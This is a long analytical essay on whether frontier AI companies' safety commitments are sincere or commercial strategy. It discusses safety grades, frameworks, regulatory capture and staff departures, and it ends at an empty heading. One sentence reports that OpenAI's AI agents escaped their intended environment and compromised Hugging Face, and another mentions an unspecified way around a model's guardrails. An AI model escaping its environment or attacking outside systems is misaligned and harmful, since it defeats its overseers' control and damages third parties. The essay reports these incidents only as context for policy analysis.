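# Leadership in AI safety and leadership in AI development: one competition or two

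## What leading in AI safety and leading in AI development mean

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete to build and sell stronger systems. Many also say they want to lead in AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from AI, whether people misuse it or it acts in ways its makers did not intend. Several governments also say they want to lead in both AI development and AI safety.

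Observers disagree about how leading in AI safety relates to leading in AI development. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, described safety as a new part of the existing race, one that China's AI industry was finding harder to treat as secondary. On that view, a lead in safety would be part of a lead in AI. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that industry insiders thought the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety, which would mean that a company that wants one must give up some of the other.

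### Leadership in development

Outsiders can judge who leads in AI development by four measures. Model capability is what a developer's best systems can do. Revenue shows how much customers will pay for them. Computing power, meaning the chips and data centres a developer owns or has contracted, limits how large a model it can train and how many people it can serve. Adoption is the number of people and organisations that use the systems. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week.

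These measures can disagree, and a lead on any of them can be brief. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ahead of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, largely because Anthropic had pursued business customers early. By October, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic's models had gone through a weak period in practical quality relative to rivals. Yet in that same quarter the company took in $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before, and its commitments to buy computing power stood at roughly $800 billion.

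The usual lists are longer for countries. Istituto Affari Internazionali's *What Does It Take to Be an AI Leader?* has five factors: economic power, innovation, adoption, regulation and governance, and technology diplomacy. Including governance makes sense in a study of national influence, but it partly settles by definition whether safety contributes to AI leadership, because a country's good safety rules then count toward its AI leadership whether or not they help it build anything. It is clearer to define development leadership by capability, revenue, computing power and adoption alone, and to ask separately whether safety adds to them.

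### Four meanings of safety leadership

People who call a company or country a leader in AI safety may mean that its products are safer, for example because its models refuse to help with cyberattacks or don't encourage distressed users to self-harm. They may mean that it does better safety research, finding methods that other developers can also use to shape, inspect or control AI systems. They may mean that it follows stricter practices, such as testing thoroughly before release, giving outside inspectors access and being willing to delay. Or they may mean that it influences the rules others follow, through laws, standards or example.

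A company can easily lead in one of these without leading in another. It can publish excellent research and still release its models in a hurry, and a weak model can be fairly safe simply because it is weak.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a ranking of developers on safety. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are American or American-owned; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are Chinese; and Mistral, which is French. The table gives their overall grades from July 2026 and their grades in two of the six domains. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use. "Safety frameworks" covers each company's written policies for managing dangerous capabilities.

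| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute counts the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation, yet Mistral, the top European developer, came last on company practice. The same gap between rules and practice can appear within a single firm. Meta scored higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on written frameworks but lower than both on current harms.

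The grades are averages of expert opinion, and each expert chose how to weigh the evidence. The best overall grade was a C+, so "leader" here means only that a company did better than the others. The Future of Life Institute publishes the index to put reputational pressure on companies that might otherwise put profit first, so the ranking is also an attempt to make developers compete on safety.

### The forms a safety commitment takes

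A safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government to test, limit, delay or oversee AI because of its dangers. The standard form among companies is the safety framework, a written policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards each one triggers. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces this pattern to the analyst Holden Karnofsky, who called it an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place. One advantage is that people who disagree about whether X is near can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

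A company can also commit itself by an act, such as withholding a release or delaying development. In 2019, OpenAI hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), calls the worry behind that hesitation misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to its later practice of releasing models step by step. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work in 2026 after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed training.

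Developers have also made joint safety commitments to governments, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026. A developer may also back a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside each company. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace the frontier, which means limiting how fast capabilities improve without stopping development. Governments can set up public safety institutes, as Britain did with what is now its AI Security Institute.

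These forms differ most in who can undo them. A developer can rewrite its own framework at any time, but it cannot repeal a law, which usually binds its rivals as well.

### Where the question came from

In 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published a charter for its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

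Under the charter's heading of technical leadership, OpenAI also held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This commitment is in tension with the charter's concern about a race, because it gives the company a reason to try to lead one.

Euronews (2026) reported that the promise to step aside is missing from the principles OpenAI published in April 2026. Altman wrote in them that he expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He did not specify what would trigger this collaboration or promise to stop competing. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the clause's status is unclear. The clause was always hard to enforce because OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and the charter provides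 no outside judge to decide which rival counts as safety-conscious.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The company calls itself an AI safety and research company, and it set out to influence the industry by building frontier models itself. Governments began addressing AI safety together in 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

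### Three views, and what would count against each

On the strategy view, safety commitments mainly serve commercial or national competition. They attract customers, staff and investors, and they can lead to rules that protect the firms already in front. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic study of pacing, cites the critics Doctorow and Horowitz on this danger. Evidence against the strategy view would be a pattern of developers giving up money or position to keep promises nobody could enforce, with no compensating gain in sight. A single sacrifice would prove little, since a firm may profit for years from the reputation it earns.

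Anthropic holds the race-to-the-top view, whose aim Amodei (2026) summed up in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as making safety something on which AI companies compete. Its holders believe a leading developer can start such a competition because rivals will copy its published methods and will match its practices to avoid losing talent and customers. They would be wrong if rivals carried on as before, or if the leader loosened its own standards to keep up. Rivals coming to resemble the leader would not be enough to prove them right. *Two Anthropics*, a blog essay, points out that similar safety frameworks at several companies could be a response to the same regulatory pressure. Practices that spread before any law required them, or that went further than the law did, would be stronger evidence.

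People who hold the restraint view think safety conflicts with speed, so a commitment counts only if it slows or limits development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that no laboratory knows how to keep AI working toward human goals, and that the faster they all race, the less likely anyone is to find out in time. Some people still at the laboratories make similar arguments. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved the problem well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The restraint view would be hard to defend if developers working at full speed solved safety problems as fast as their new models created them. If one company slowed down and a less careful rival took its place, that would count against one company slowing down alone, but not against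 a joint slowdown.

These views overlap more than their supporters sometimes admit. Amodei says that the race to the top works through "market-like forces", so evidence that safety attracts staff or customers fits his view and the strategy view equally well. The two views differ when safety brings no commercial advantage. He also accepts an important point from the restraint view, that a leading company accelerates the whole field even though it has more influence to raise other companies' standards. By September 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow down.

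### Why motive is hard to read

A company's motives are hard to infer from its actions because the same act often serves both safety and profit. A model that follows instructions reliably is both less dangerous and easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way to regulate frontier AI, argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and that fierce competition alone should lead companies to put considerable effort into preventing ordinary accidents. Because catastrophes are rare and very uncertain, work to prevent them brings no dependable advantage over rivals. Spending on that work is therefore better evidence that a developer cares about safety than spending on making a chatbot dependable.

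It is still imperfect evidence. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) acknowledges that fear of costly regulation can also make a profit-seeking company careful. A reputation for worrying about catastrophe may also have commercial value.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes its legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A decision that served both money and safety would meet that duty, but an outsider could not tell from it which came first.

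Readers of that filing have drawn opposite lessons from it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, considered its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, including a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the company had played the danger down a good deal to sound normal. Anthropic might have included the warning out of honesty, or because its lawyers wanted protection against later lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the company also told investors its safety stance could do harm by bringing on "political backlash" and disproportionate regulation.

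Some critics infer a company's aims from its behaviour rather than its statements. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead to do safety research. Anthropic's behaviour so far cannot confirm this, because a company that only wanted to win would act in much the same way until it was time to give up the lead.

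## The case that safety commitments are commercial strategy

People who see safety commitments as commercial strategy start from how companies benefit from them. Some think AI executives exaggerate the danger on purpose, while others think the executives mean what they say and profit from it anyway. The argument is stronger when it allows for sincerity, because its proponents then need to show only that a commitment can bring in money or weaken rivals, not that there is a hidden plan.

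### How a commitment can pay

A developer can advertise a model by warning that it is dangerous. If the developer says a new system is too dangerous to release, buyers and investors may conclude that it is very powerful, which creates demand for a safer version. Trent (2026) made this charge in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that its name is "existential risk". Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has some sympathy with people who make this charge. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) noted that Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, largely because of its cybersecurity skills, and two months later released a version with guardrails under the name Fable.

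The advertising works because the same ability often makes a model both dangerous and useful. A system that finds security flaws can serve a criminal or a bank's own security team, so even an honest warning also describes what the product can do. In Stratechery's *Myth and Mythos*, Thompson granted that Anthropic's history gave reason for cynicism, but he took seriously the possibility that the warning was honest, adding that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf did eventually come. Warnings can also backfire. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently after learning of a way around Fable's guardrails, and the company had to disable both models for every customer.

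Talk of catastrophe may also shift responsibility. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) called it misdirection and complained that Altman and Amodei describe an existential threat as if they were passive witnesses to something somebody else should prevent. The audience for this talk is lawmakers and the public, and the company gains if they come to see the harm as a fact of nature instead of a result of its decisions.

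A reputation for safety can also set a product apart. Thompson explained why AI companies need to differentiate their products. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models. Other developers, mainly Chinese, then distil those models by training cheaper ones on their outputs, and release the results openly. If customers come to regard models as interchangeable, they will buy on price, and most of the profit will go to chipmakers or to whichever company has the direct relationship with the user. A developer that copies a model's abilities through distillation doesn't also acquire customers' trust in the company that made it. A hospital that has no good way to compare two models' reliability might pick the supplier that seems more careful, and stay with it.

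*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) describes Anthropic's support for safety and regulation as part of its brand identity. Some critics consider that brand valuable enough to attack. The Center for AI Safety joined a coalition in November to challenge the company's safety branding ahead of its planned share sale, according to the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The center takes the risk of AI catastrophe seriously, so it objects that Anthropic's conduct falls short of the company's own warnings, and it accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself.

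Safety also gives a developer a respectable reason to deny its model to competitors. A rival that depended on the model must switch to a weaker one, which extends the developer's lead. Anthropic's decision to limit the help that Fable 5 would give with AI research fits both a commercial and a safety description. Thompson, quoted in Reece (2026), saw "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision" and observed that the company's employees and supporters saw a regrettable but understandable safety decision.

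### Raising rivals' costs

A developer that can't withhold anything from its rivals may still gain if the law makes competing more expensive, which economists call raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until smaller firms give up, in the hope of uncertain profits later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if no rival leaves the market, because firms with higher costs produce less and the leader can then charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

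Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms, each of which produces until the cost of one more unit (its marginal cost) equals that price. The dominant firm serves whatever demand the fringe leaves. Now suppose a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost. The fringe supplies less, so the dominant firm can sell its old output at a higher price, and it gains if that price rises by more than its own average cost. The price rise at unchanged output follows from the model:

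Δp = ΔMC / [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost, and σ is the dominant firm's share of the market. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly buyers' demand and the fringe's supply respond to price. If the dominant firm has half the market, the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the supply elasticity is 1, the bracket equals 2, so a rule that adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost raises the price by $5. The dominant firm gains as long as the rule adds less than $5 to its own average cost. If even the smallest price increase would drive buyers away, the price can't rise and the dominant firm gains nothing this way.

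A leader can therefore bear real costs and still profit, so it is a weak defence of OpenAI or Anthropic to say that they too would have to obey the rules they ask for. Salop and Scheffman also found that where barriers keep newcomers out, a measure that raises every firm's costs equally can increase the whole industry's profits. That could help explain why leading companies welcome a proposal from one of their rivals. Trent pointed out that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours with Amodei's call to pace the frontier.

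The model fits AI imperfectly, partly because much of the cost of audits, dangerous-capability tests and safety staff is fixed. A developer pays roughly the same whether a thousand people use its model or a hundred million. Fixed costs hurt small firms by raising their average costs, which can drive some out and discourage others from entering, but they don't make an extra unit more expensive to supply. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, notes that the traditional theory had concentrated on variable costs and extends it to fixed ones. Some of the leaders' most troublesome competitors are also in China, where an American rule may not reach them, and give their models away. A law that bound only American companies could raise the leaders' costs without affecting those competitors.

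A rule that burdens rivals is not necessarily bad. In Salop and Scheffman's analysis, buyers can be better off even at a higher price if a standard improves a product and more people want it. They counted only buyers' benefits and firms' profits, but a rule that prevented a disaster would also benefit people who never bought the product.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how such rules find political support. He had taken a government job reviewing proposed regulations in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He recalled being surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

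Yandle's example is laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The two groups need not conspire or even like each other. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought self-interested groups did best when there was a large public concern to address, since citizens could then believe that a rule served only the public interest.

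In AI policy the Baptists would be researchers and campaigners who fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be established developers who want fewer competitors. The theory does not settle whether the Baptists are right. Sunday closing may reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers profit from it, and their support is no evidence that alcohol is harmless. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, but an AI company executive can be both, with a real fear of the technology and a large shareholding in the firm that regulation would protect.

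### The 2023 licensing dispute

Critics first made this charge prominently against OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the country should create an agency that would license AI systems above some level of capability and could withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards. OpenAI had the best-known AI product in the world and was well placed to qualify. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction to bring in rules that would damage open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

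Altman said that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, and OpenAI proposed exempting models below a high threshold of capability. This weakens the accusation that OpenAI wanted to crush small newcomers. It is a weaker answer to the worry about serious challengers, who would need a licence just as they came close to catching up. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a commercial interest, since it was releasing the weights of its Llama models and stood to lose from licensing. If a commercial interest discredits Altman's argument for licensing, it also discredits LeCun's argument against it.

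OpenAI has also opposed some regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed European officials not to class general-purpose AI systems as high-risk by default in the EU's AI Act. In 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before releasing powerful models. A company might behave this way because it wants only the rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, or because its leaders have changed their minds about the danger or come to worry more about China. Congress never passed the licensing scheme, so nobody can check whether it would have protected OpenAI.

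### Thompson on useful sincerity

Thompson's account of Anthropic does not assume bad faith. In the central passage of his June essay, reproduced in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* on the writer Molly White's website, he argued that the company's safety justifications work because its people believe them. They think nobody else takes superintelligence seriously enough to be properly afraid of it, and that belief excuses a series of policies and confrontations that outsiders find cynical or naive.

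Thompson wrote that it was "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that every policy flowing from Anthropic's beliefs was also good for business. The business gains because those beliefs motivate its staff. Researchers get to build what he called "a machine god" while thinking of themselves as the people responsible enough to do it. Because they believe that the company must succeed for AI to go well, they have little reason to resist its business side. He contrasted this with OpenAI, a research laboratory that accidentally became a consumer company through ChatGPT, then went through internal conflict and lost many people to Anthropic.

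In *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, Olson similarly traced the company's "ruthless efficiency" partly to its mission-obsessed culture, and reported that about 2,000 employees had launched more than 30 products and features in January alone. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) found the same conviction more alarming. He compared Anthropic to a religion whose priesthood alone can be trusted with superintelligence, though he doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence. He also quoted Thompson's conclusion that Anthropic does not think anyone else should be making frontier models.

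Thompson compared only two companies, and he did so after one had overtaken the other. The companies differ in more than conviction, and Anthropic's early pursuit of business customers might explain much of its success independently of its beliefs about superintelligence. The match between Anthropic's convictions and its commercial interests was also imperfect, since at least one controversial policy was bad for business. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Thompson reported in Stratechery that the company was retreating from data retention policies that had caused a backlash, and he attributed the change to its need for revenue and strong competition from OpenAI. That retreat fits a more modest version of his argument, in which the company's convictions may be sincere but market pressure helps determine which of the resulting policies survive.

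### Karpf on relying on good intentions

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, also accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because its rivals might. But he objected to letting a competitor in that race design the remedy. He argued that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, that the company could revise them when they got in its way, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

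Karpf's best example is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy penalties. He then asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that if they earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, many will eventually apply to work there, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in the company. He thought the evaluators would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, more than bank supervisors.

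This argument is about institutions, and it would hold even if Amodei's motives were entirely good. His moral concerns and self-interest can sometimes align, as when a safer model also sells better, so Karpf overstated the argument when he wrote in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that they cannot. But Karpf needs only the weaker claim that nobody should rely on their continuing to align. His evidence about the share sale is less convincing, because he did not show that staying private would have made Anthropic's models safer or slowed their development.

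### The charge of seeking a monopoly

Others see a plain attempt to shut out competition. Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, argued that large companies love regulation because compliance is a fixed cost that they can easily bear and newcomers often cannot. She drew on the economist George Stigler, who won a Nobel Prize partly for showing how industries turn regulation to their own benefit. One of her examples is Philip Morris, which lobbied for a law restricting cigarette marketing. The company held about half the American market at the time, and the law took away the marketing tools that a new brand would have needed.

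It is a good example of a bootlegger at work, but it gives no reason to think that cigarettes are safe. Her airline example is weaker. She pointed out that established carriers predicted more crashes if the government let others compete, but that fatal crashes became much rarer after deregulation in 1978. Congress removed controls on fares, routes and entry but left federal safety rules for aircraft and pilots in force. This suggests that an industry can have both open competition and strict safety regulation.

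Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, made a narrower accusation about open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In July 2026 Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter supporting a permissive policy toward them. Bokhari acknowledged that Amodei had said he was not seeking to ban them as a category, but argued that mandatory safety testing and a crackdown on large-scale distillation could still hold them back considerably.

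These critics want different things. Coulter treats the warnings as a pretext and objects to the regulation itself. Karpf wants tougher regulation that the companies have not written. He cited Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Thompson suspects that money is only part of the aim. Stratechery summarised his view of Amodei's pacing proposal as unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI".

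### From benefit to motive

A company's gain from a policy does not show why it adopted the policy. Karpf complained that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. But a developer that sincerely thought such testing prevented disasters would probably test its own models first and then ask for a law covering everyone, and so would a developer that wanted to burden its rivals.

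Safety and profit can also coincide without anybody planning it. Frontier development costs so much that a company whose principles regularly lost it money would soon fall behind. The companies still at the frontier will therefore tend to be those whose principles are profitable, or at least cost little. Thompson's coincidence then looks less surprising, because the companies whose principles conflicted with profit have already fallen behind.

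The strategy view can also become impossible to refute. Its proponents can interpret withholding a model as creating mystique, and releasing it as evidence that the developer never believed the warnings. They can call support for a law regulatory capture, opposition to it evasion, and a costly delay an investment in reputation. We learn little about a company's conduct from an explanation that would fit the opposite conduct equally well. The companies' own reasoning can be just as flexible. *Two Anthropics* sets out the argument that a developer that cares about safety has to be commercially competitive, or developers who care less will set the frontier. By that argument, almost anything profitable can count as a contribution to safety.

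To answer this objection, people who hold the strategy view must say beforehand what a commercially minded developer would not do. One way is to compare companies with similar interests. OpenAI and Google also sell access to closed models, so free open-weight models threaten them too, yet Bokhari lists both among the signatories of the July letter. On a simple commercial account, both would have refused to sign, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's beliefs may have made the difference, or it may have had more to lose, since Google has other large businesses to fall back on. Knowing how much of each company's revenue depended on closed models would help to separate these explanations.

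Commercial interest also becomes the better explanation if a developer's support for a rule rises when the rule starts to favour it and falls when its market position changes, with no new evidence about the danger in between. Internal records could show how executives expected a policy to affect competitors before they chose it, and whether they had considered an equally safe alternative that would have hurt rivals less. The most telling evidence would be a leading company's support for a strict rule that exempts smaller competitors, or for one that requires a practice the company has not yet adopted and would find expensive. Repeated support for such rules would make it hard to call the company a bootlegger, but the label would fit well if it supported strict rules only when it already complied with them.

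## The case for competing on safety, and whether staff and customers reward it

Anthropic's leaders can accept much of the strategy view, since they agree that safety can attract staff and customers. If a developer gains by being careful, its rivals have a reason to copy it even if they worry little about the danger. Anthropic's plan for the industry works only if someone does reward safety and rivals respond by becoming safer.

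### Amodei's account

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that he and his co-founders meant to reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as their own. Other companies could adopt the technical safety methods that Anthropic published. Its responsible practices would attract the best researchers and encourage competitors to adopt similar practices. Its detailed public analyses of risk would help society oversee AI. If all this worked, total risk would be lower than in a world without Anthropic.

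Amodei was most concrete about recruitment. Anthropic has hired from thousands of candidates, and many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice. When one of them accepts, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he wrote, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compared the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thought people underestimate it because nobody coordinates it.

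Outsiders often describe the idea differently. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, the computer scientist Bau (2026) took it to mean building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious laboratory could set the norms. Amodei rejects part of that description. He wrote that the point was to set an example that market pressure would spread, not to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes unsafe AI. He thinks the strategy works better for a laboratory that leads the field, though a follower still has some effect. That gives Anthropic a reason to lead, even though he admits that leading accelerates the whole field.

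The strategy therefore reduces risk only if the improvement in other companies' practices outweighs the danger from the extra speed. Both are hard to measure. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, despite many mistakes. *Two Anthropics* argues that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for their revenue and contracts. A rival that is losing customers to Anthropic might try to win them back by loosening restrictions instead of matching its safeguards.

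### Whether rivals copied Anthropic

Research methods can spread quickly, since a company that reads about a technique avoids most of the work of inventing it. In October 2023 Anthropic published a way to break a small language model's internal activity into features that people could interpret. By the following summer OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published work using the same technique on larger models, without any government telling them to. A separate group of researchers had published a similar method a few weeks before Anthropic, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit. Using a technique in research is also much less demanding than holding back a product because of what the technique reveals.

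Safety frameworks are the usual example of a copied practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first and that 11 other companies followed. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, which Anthropic counted as a success of the policy. But governments were asking for such documents during the same period.

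| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| Autumn 2023 | Britain asks leading developers for their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies promise governments at the Seoul summit to publish one |
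| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework, a week before the Paris summit that served as the deadline |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that three of the Seoul signatories already had a detailed policy: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So at most two signatories could have copied Anthropic before making a formal promise to governments, and Google DeepMind published so close to the summit that it may well have had the summit in mind. OpenAI is the strongest evidence of imitation, because it published within three months of Anthropic and in much more detail than the British request required. Meta took 17 months and met a deadline that governments had set.

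Government requests don't fully explain why companies published frameworks either. Sixteen companies made the Seoul promise, but only twelve companies worldwide had published a framework by December 2025, so at least four signatories had not kept it. The idea of a framework also appears to have come from companies, since GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including in California. Anthropic probably changed its rivals' behavior, but for most of them the change seems to have come through officials who turned a voluntary practice into a request and later into a law. That influence on safety is real, but it is weaker evidence for the "market-like forces" in Amodei's theory.

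Embedded evaluators may be following the same route. Anthropic committed to them unilaterally in autumn 2026, and Amodei points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind gave evaluators more access than the accord recommends, competition would be a more likely cause than the accord.

Companies can also put pressure on each other through public criticism. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has publicly criticised Anthropic for not testing well enough whether its models could automate AI research, which is what one would hope to see in a competition on safety. When Anthropic loosened some of its framework's promises in 2026 and introduced new risk reports, GovAI's researchers hoped that rivals would copy the reports, but feared they would use the looser promises as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

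*Two Anthropics* proposes comparing how fast safety practices spread with how fast capabilities do, and judges that capabilities were spreading faster as of May 2026. The comparison is rough, because a company can publish a framework in a week and take years to follow it properly. But it addresses the right problem, since a practice that reaches the whole industry 17 months late may arrive after the models for which it mattered most.

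### Whether staff reward safety

Researchers can judge a developer's safety work better than customers can, and few people can train frontier models. If these researchers preferred careful employers, companies would have to take notice. However, Amodei's evidence for this comes from the company that did the hiring, and he did not name the practices or the rivals. A rival that becomes "interested" in a practice may ask a recruiter about it without adopting it.

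Data on staff movements fit his account without proving it. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its recruits to the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Safety may be part of the reason, but Anthropic was also growing quickly, and early employees of a company whose value is multiplying have a strong financial reason to stay. Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its recruits even though safety is much less central to its identity.

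The evidence became less favorable to Anthropic in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

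The two departures have different implications for the theory. A researcher who leaves OpenAI over safety and joins a more careful competitor creates the pressure Amodei describes. If a researcher instead leaves Anthropic and condemns both companies, that suggests the leader's standards are too low, and that researchers who want higher ones may have no frontier developer to move to. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people took this advice, companies might improve their practices to win them back. But they might equally replace those who left with people who worry less about safety, leaving fewer employees to object and fewer candidates asking for X.

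The next day OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

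The dispute is an unusually good test of whether competition for staff rewards safety. Researchers who value outside evaluation now have a specific reason to turn OpenAI down and to tell it why. If Amodei is right, OpenAI should find it harder to hire them and should respond by giving clearer protection to staff who deal with evaluators. If OpenAI fills the posts easily and changes nothing, competition for researchers is putting little pressure on it.

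Employees may also be losing some bargaining power, because a developer that depends less on scarce researchers has less to fear from their disapproval. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

### Whether customers reward safety

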